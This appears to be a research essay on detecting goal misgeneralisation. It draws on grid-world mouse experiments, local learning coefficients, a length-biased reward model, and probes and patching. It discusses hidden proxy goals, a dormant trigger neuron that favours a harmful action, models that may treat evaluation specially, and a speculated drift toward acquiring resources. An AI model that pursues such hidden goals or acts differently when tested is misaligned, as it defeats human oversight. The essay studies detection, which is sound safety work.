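A developing ability shows in a network's behaviour once training has gone far enough, but a wrong goal can stay hidden for longer, because a network may pursue it throughout training and still do everything its designers want. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) defines this problem, which is called goal misgeneralisation. During training, a proxy goal leads to much the same behaviour as the intended goal. In new situations, the network keeps its skills but acts as if it were using them to pursue the proxy.

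*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) distinguishes goal misgeneralisation from goal misspecification, where the designer's own objective is wrong. In one of its examples, a game-playing agent was rewarded if and only if it collected a coin. The objective was right, but the agent learned to go to the end of the level, which in training nearly always coincided with getting the coin.

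### A mouse that goes to the corner

In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) trained networks on an even simpler task. A mouse moves around an 11 by 11 grid of open cells and earns more reward the sooner it reaches a piece of cheese. If the cheese is always in the top left corner during training, "go to the corner" and "go to the cheese" earn the same reward in every episode. Elliott and colleagues cite *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* as showing that an agent trained this way heads for the corner even when the cheese is somewhere else.

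In the main experiment, the cheese was in the corner in 32% of episodes and in a random cell in the rest. Training typically went through three phases. The mouse first moved up or left at random. Next it headed for the corner and took the cheese only if it lay on the way. Finally it went straight to the cheese. The second phase's rule reaches the cheese from 4,235 of the 14,520 possible arrangements of mouse and cheese, or 29%. An agent following that rule would look perfect to someone who tested it only with the cheese in the corner.

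To explain why training might favour the corner, Elliott and colleagues extended the trade-off between loss and complexity to agents. In place of the loss they use regret, which is how far an agent's expected reward falls short of the best possible. They prove, for environments where an optimal agent almost always gets the best possible reward, that the posterior favours the policy (the rule for choosing actions) with the lowest

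n · regret + LLC · log n,

where n is the number of episodes and LLC is the local learning coefficient. If the cheese never leaves the corner, both policies have zero regret and the simpler one wins however large n is.

A few informative episodes may not be enough to change this. Suppose the cheese lies in a random cell in 1% of episodes. The corner-going mouse misses it in 71% of those episodes, so its regret is about 0.007, ignoring the speed bonus. The LLC of the cheese-seeking phase is about 455 higher than that of the corner-going phase, by Elliott and colleagues' estimates. With these numbers, the formula favours the corner until n reaches roughly 880,000. This is only an illustration, because the LLC estimates come from a different mixture of episodes and the formula omits smaller terms. Elliott and colleagues also say that how the posterior relates to gradient descent is still an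 open question.

They suggest that the same reasoning could apply to more worrying goals. Across many environments, a general policy of acquiring resources might be simpler to represent than a separate policy for each task, so training might favour it even if it gets slightly less reward. They report no experiment testing this.

One remedy changes the training objective and doesn't require looking inside the network. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* shows that goal misgeneralisation can occur when training approximately maximises average reward, but not when it minimises the worst-case expected regret. In the example, the rare episodes hardly affect the average. But if the cheese lies next to the mouse on the side away from the corner, a mouse that goes to the corner gets no reward, and its regret is close to 1. In grid worlds, standard training on random levels led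 to misgeneralisation. Methods that choose levels by their regret were more robust, although they didn't always find the minimax policy. The designer must still be able to generate levels in which the two goals lead to different behaviour.

### The argument for measuring responses

Where nobody knows which situations would separate the goals, one might hope to find the difference inside the network. The argument for doing this with susceptibilities or the LLC has four premises:

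1. Networks with equal training loss can differ in what they pursue.
2. The difference changes the loss around the trained weights, or the response to some probe data.
3. Sampling can measure that change.
4. An analyst can recognise the change as goal-relevant structure without having seen the behaviour. (Goal-relevant structure is the internal organisation that determines what a model pursues in situations its training did not settle.)

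The mouse example, in which one network pursues the corner and another the cheese, shows that networks with equal loss can pursue different things, at least in small systems. The parentheses networks in *Patterning* similarly show that networks with equal loss can use different algorithms. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues conclude that standard testing and evaluation can't give assurance that widely deployed, generally intelligent systems are safe. The mouse example alone doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because a standard test, moving the cheese, would reveal the difference. Their concern is more convincing for language models, because nobody can list all the ways an intended goal and a proxy might differ.

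### Two goals with the same geometry

*Patterning* starts from Structural Bayesianism, the hypothesis that the local posterior encodes a network's internal structure. A network with two weights is a counterexample to the strongest form of this hypothesis, which says that every difference in structure shows up in the posterior for the training data.

Let c be 1 if a move leads toward the corner, and let e be 1 if it leads toward the cheese. The network gives the move a score of u·c + v·e, and the correct score is e. In training, c and e are always equal, so the loss on a move toward both is

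(u + v − 1)².

A corner-going network has u = 1 and v = 0, while a cheese-seeking one has u = 0 and v = 1. Both have zero loss, and shifting their weights by Δu and Δv gives both a loss of (Δu + Δv)². The networks therefore cannot be distinguished by any measurement of the training loss around their weights, or by any response to training examples.

Now let the score be u²·c + v·e instead. The same two settings still solve the task, but varying u alone has different effects:

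corner-going: (2Δu + Δu²)² ≈ 4Δu²,

cheese-seeking: Δu⁴.

The LLC of u is therefore 1/2 in the first network and 1/4 in the second, although the LLC of the whole network is 1/2 in both. Measuring one component can show a difference that does not appear in the whole-network value, even using only training data. Deep networks multiply weights together in many places, so exact ties like the one in the first example are probably rare. But the difference between two goals may still be too small to measure.

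### The LLC of corner-seekers and cheese-seekers

Elliott and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that a difference in goals can affect the geometry. They estimated the LLC in each phase for 23 networks trained on the mixed episodes. They then repeated the estimates using only states with the cheese in the corner, where the corner-going and cheese-seeking policies both have zero regret.

| What the mouse does | Mean LLC, training mixture | Mean LLC, cheese in the corner only |
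|---|---|---|
| Moves up or left at random | 30.92 | 44.56 |
| Heads for the corner | 106.80 | 102.54 |
| Heads for the cheese | 561.52 | 245.72 |

On the restricted states, the mean LLC more than doubles between the last two phases, even though the mouse earns the same reward in both. This is plausibly because a cheese-seeking network uses the cheese's position even when the cheese is in the corner, so changing more of its weights can alter the mouse's path.

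Classifying a single network this way would be harder. The restricted estimates have spreads of 34.07 for the corner-going phase and 149.16 for the cheese-seeking phase. Elliott and colleagues call these figures sample variances but use the symbol for a standard deviation. They also report that the restricted estimates vary much more within and between runs than the ordinary ones. If the figures are standard deviations, the two groups overlap considerably. Assuming roughly normal distributions, a cut-off at 150 would then misclassify about 8% of the corner-going networks and 26% of the cheese-seeking ones.

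Elliott and colleagues conclude that the geometry reveals structure that behavioural metrics alone can't detect. Regret on the restricted states does miss this structure, but several shortest paths usually lead to the corner, so two mice with equal regret can still choose different moves. Comparing the networks' action probabilities on those states would be a fairer behavioural baseline, but the paper doesn't report this comparison. On the training mixture, regret drops when the mouse starts to seek the cheese, so the LLC doesn't change before behaviour does.

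The LLC estimate also drifted down in the later part of both the corner-going and cheese-seeking phases, while the policy stayed much the same. Elliott and colleagues attribute this drift to the network settling into a simpler representation. A monitor that treated every change in the LLC as a possible change of goal would therefore give false alarms.

A safety test would also need a slightly different comparison, between networks trained with cheese only in the corner, some of which had nevertheless learned to seek the cheese. The corner-going networks here came from an earlier point in the same training runs and had already been trained with cheese in other cells. Cheese-seeking networks may be hard to produce from corner episodes alone, since the theory predicts that such training favours the corner.

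### Solutions and triggers out of reach

A localised posterior covers only weights near the trained ones. In the example with 1% informative episodes, the switch at n ≈ 880,000 is a jump between two distant regions of weight space, so sampling around the corner-going network would not show that a cheese-seeking solution was about to become more probable. This matters for predicting what further training will do, but not for identifying the current network's goal, which depends on the weights it already has.

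A more serious difficulty is that the probe data must engage the structure in question. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, point out that changing one component's weights has exactly the same effect on a prediction as patching the component's altered output into the unaltered network. So varying a component's weights can reveal something on a given text only if it changes the component's output on that text.

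Imagine a neuron that adds

max(0, w·t − 1)

to the score of a harmful action, where t is the strength of some trigger in the text. Training texts all have t = 0, and training has left w at 1.5. The neuron stays off until t exceeds 0.67. On training text, the value of w makes no difference at all, so only the localising Gaussian limits how far w moves during sampling. With the strength Baker and colleagues used, w varies with a standard deviation of about 0.06.

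At t = 0.5, the neuron would switch on only if w reached 2, nearly nine standard deviations away, so no realistic number of samples would find it. At t = 0.65, w needs to reach only 1.54, which it does in about a quarter of the samples. The loss on that text would then vary from sample to sample, even though the network's ordinary output on it is still harmless. Sampling could therefore detect the problem at trigger strengths from about 0.62, whereas it appears in the network's behaviour only from 0.67. The margin is narrow, but a response measurement can sometimes detect a dormant pathway that running the network on the same text would miss.

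However, the usual observable, the extra training loss from varying the component, wouldn't detect this. It doesn't depend on w, so w adds nothing to its covariance with the loss on the probe text. The analyst would need an observable that depends on w, such as the loss on a second text that nearly triggers the neuron. Finding two such texts without already suspecting the trigger could be very hard.

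Measuring per-token susceptibilities over a large and varied collection of text should work reasonably well for detecting goals that ordinary text often activates. It won't detect a goal whose trigger is as specific as a password, unless the collection contains something close to that trigger.

### The cost and quality of the measurements

Elliott and colleagues could estimate the LLC with little compute because the grid world is tiny. An agent's weights determine which episodes it experiences, so the team ran fresh episodes with the slightly altered policy at every sampling step. For a language model that works on a task for hours, each step could require many long runs. Old episodes can be reused if they are reweighted by how probable they are under the altered policy, but Elliott and colleagues chose fresh ones because these usually give less noisy estimates.

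Reward models avoid this problem because their training data are fixed pairs of answers. Even so, computing the response matrix for the 9-billion-parameter reward model took Wang and colleagues about 2,000 hours on B200 processors. They say they lack good theoretical control over how their samples relate to the intended posterior.

Ji and colleagues checked whether such geometry follows function in Pythia-1B. They used interventions to find a circuit for matching brackets, then measured all 144 attention heads and MLP layers at 154 training checkpoints. Because standard sampling moved the weights far enough to change the model's predictions, they kept their samples within a region where the predictions stayed the same. They also calculated the Fisher information, which measures how steeply the loss rises as the weights change.

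Changes in a component's total Fisher information tended to accompany changes in its causal effect, with a median partial rank correlation of 0.51 between adjacent checkpoints, but this correlation largely reflected a trend shared by the whole model. A count of the constrained directions, which is closer to the LLC, was more specific to each component, but it didn't track the growth of a component already in the circuit. Someone monitoring the geometry of one component could easily mistake a model-wide change for a new role in that component, or miss a role that was growing. Goals would also be harder to study than brackets, which the researchers chose because the right algorithm is known, since no comparable standard exists for a goal.

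### Recognising a goal without a label

Ji and colleagues acknowledge that measurements of geometry can't by themselves show which computation a change reflects. For example, LLCs of 103 and 246 don't on their own identify the first behaviour as "corner" and the second as "cheese". Elliott and colleagues could interpret these values because they had classified each checkpoint by what the mouse did with the cheese in every possible position.

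One could instead build reference networks with known goals and compare the unknown network with them. The parentheses experiment in *Patterning* worked roughly like this, using examples of both algorithms to find which data favoured each. But someone first has to think of the goals, and training a network to pursue a goal usually requires situations in which that goal leads to distinctive behaviour. Those situations could also be used to test the unknown network directly. Reference networks would be more useful if such tests were expensive or dangerous to run, or if the unknown network might behave differently when tested.

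The more promising reply is to cluster the responses without labels and then interpret the clusters. This has some precedent, since Wang, Baker and colleagues noticed the group of spacing tokens without looking for it, and Gordon and colleagues found hundreds of readable clusters. For the mouse, one would cluster states by how the network's components respond to them. If the cheese is in the corner in every state, grouping states by distance to the corner is the same as grouping them by distance to the cheese, so the clusters couldn't show which one is the goal. If the cheese also appears elsewhere, a cluster of states equally far from the corner would help identify the goal, but so would watching the mouse for a few episodes.

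Clustering might add more in a language model, where an analyst doesn't know what to vary. Suppose a cluster joined exam questions, whatever their subject, with passages that mention grading. The analyst might suspect that the model treats evaluation as a special case, a hypothesis nobody had thought of, and write prompts to test it behaviourally. Using clusters to suggest hypotheses is more modest than reading goals directly from a response matrix, but it doesn't require the method to supply labels. The clusters Gordon and colleagues found mostly concern grammar, formatting and word use, so it is unclear whether goals would appear among them.

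### A reward model that preferred long answers

The reward-model study examines a system closer to one people might deploy. The model was meant to score the quality of an answer, but length was a convenient proxy. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that people prefer the longer answer in 56–63% of pairs across open preference datasets, and that reward models turn this mild imbalance into a strong preference. They regard such style biases as a test case for alignment, because if we can't control even these, we have little hope of controlling anything more consequential.

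The researchers already knew about the bias and built their observables from a benchmark designed to expose it. The study is therefore evidence that response measurements can help correct a known proxy, but not that they can discover an unknown one. The correction also worked much better for chat than for code. On Hard questions, where the wrong answer is longer or more heavily formatted, accuracy rose from 29.9% to 65.9% for chat but only from 29.1% to 29.4% for code.

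Even with the bias identified, it took more analysis to work out what the reweighting had changed. The new weights tended to be lower where the preferred answer was longer (correlation −0.228). They also correlated with numbered lists, bullet points and headings, but these correlations nearly vanished among pairs of similar length. Wang and colleagues infer that the reweighting did not act on formatting separately from length.

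A second target used fifteen observables, one for each combination of five kinds of question and three levels of difficulty. It avoided the first target's collapse on harmless questions that sound dangerous, where Easy accuracy fell by only 1.7 points. But Hard accuracy rose less, by 10.2 points, and accuracy on the other benchmark fell further, by 4.3 points. More detailed observables let the researchers protect an ability they knew the first attempt had damaged, but the researchers couldn't have protected abilities that neither benchmark measured.

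For comparison, Wang and colleagues use SteerRM, a method by Sun and colleagues that needs no retraining. SteerRM finds formatting-related features in a sparse autoencoder and suppresses them while the reward model runs. The table gives changes in accuracy in percentage points.

| Base model | Patterning, Hard | Patterning, Easy | SteerRM, Hard | SteerRM, Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | +16.0 | −17.7 | +5.7 | −4.3 |
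| Llama 3.1 8B | +2.8 | −2.1 | +9.2 | −5.0 |

The table shows that an intervention on activations, which takes much less compute, can compete with susceptibilities when the analyst knows which bias to look for and a suitable autoencoder exists. It doesn't show which method is better in general, because the two methods changed different reward models built on the same base models, and patterning used the weights transferred from the 9-billion-parameter model.

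### Cheaper ways to look

Simply changing the input is the baseline against which to judge any internal method. For the mouse, that means moving the cheese, and one episode is enough to show whether the agent goes to the corner.

Activation patching can then locate the structure behind the result. In a cheese-seeking network, one would record activations with the cheese in one cell, patch them into a run with the cheese in another, and see which components redirect the mouse. In a network that ignores the cheese completely, both runs give the same output, so patching has no difference to restore, but ablation could still show which components send the mouse to the corner. For a dormant pathway in a language model, both methods become useful once someone finds text that triggers it. They then give more specific evidence about the mechanism than a response averaged over many weight settings.

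Linear probes require even less work. An analyst could record activations while moving the cheese around and train a probe to read off its position. If no layer contains that information, the network can't be seeking the cheese, although a linear probe would miss information stored in a more complicated form. A successful probe is less conclusive, since it doesn't show that the network uses the information. Wang and colleagues describe how Fein and colleagues (2026) applied probes to reward models and documented biases in five of them, including preferences for length and sycophancy. Where the models represented a bias linearly, the researchers removed it by projecting the corresponding direction out of the activations. As with SteerRM, they had to decide which biases to examine.

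If a goal might have changed during fine-tuning, one can run the model from before and after on the same texts to see where their activations differ most. This requires neither posterior sampling nor a theory of what the differences mean. It narrows the search to what fine-tuning changed, which is often what a developer wants to know. It can't find a goal that the model already had, and large differences may reflect harmless changes in style. One could also compare how the two versions respond to perturbations of the data distribution, but that would be worthwhile only if it revealed something that comparing activations did not.

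None of the studies by Elliott, Wang, Baker, Gordon and their respective colleagues detected a goal in a language model before its behaviour revealed it. Baker and colleagues and Gordon and colleagues measured circuits and patterns in text. Elliott and colleagues studied agents whose goals they could determine by moving the cheese, and Wang and colleagues corrected a preference that people already knew about. Neither of these two groups tested whether an internal signal precedes misaligned behaviour during fine-tuning. Such a test would follow a model checkpoint by checkpoint and apply the same early-warning standard as for abilities.

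A blind test on small networks would be a reasonable next step. One team would train some networks to seek the corner and others to seek the cheese, then continue training all of them with the cheese only in the corner until their rewards matched. A second team would receive the weights and the corner episodes, but no episodes with the cheese elsewhere and no list of possible goals. It would describe each network's goal, using susceptibilities in one condition and probes, ablations and action probabilities in another. The first team would then move the cheese and score the descriptions.
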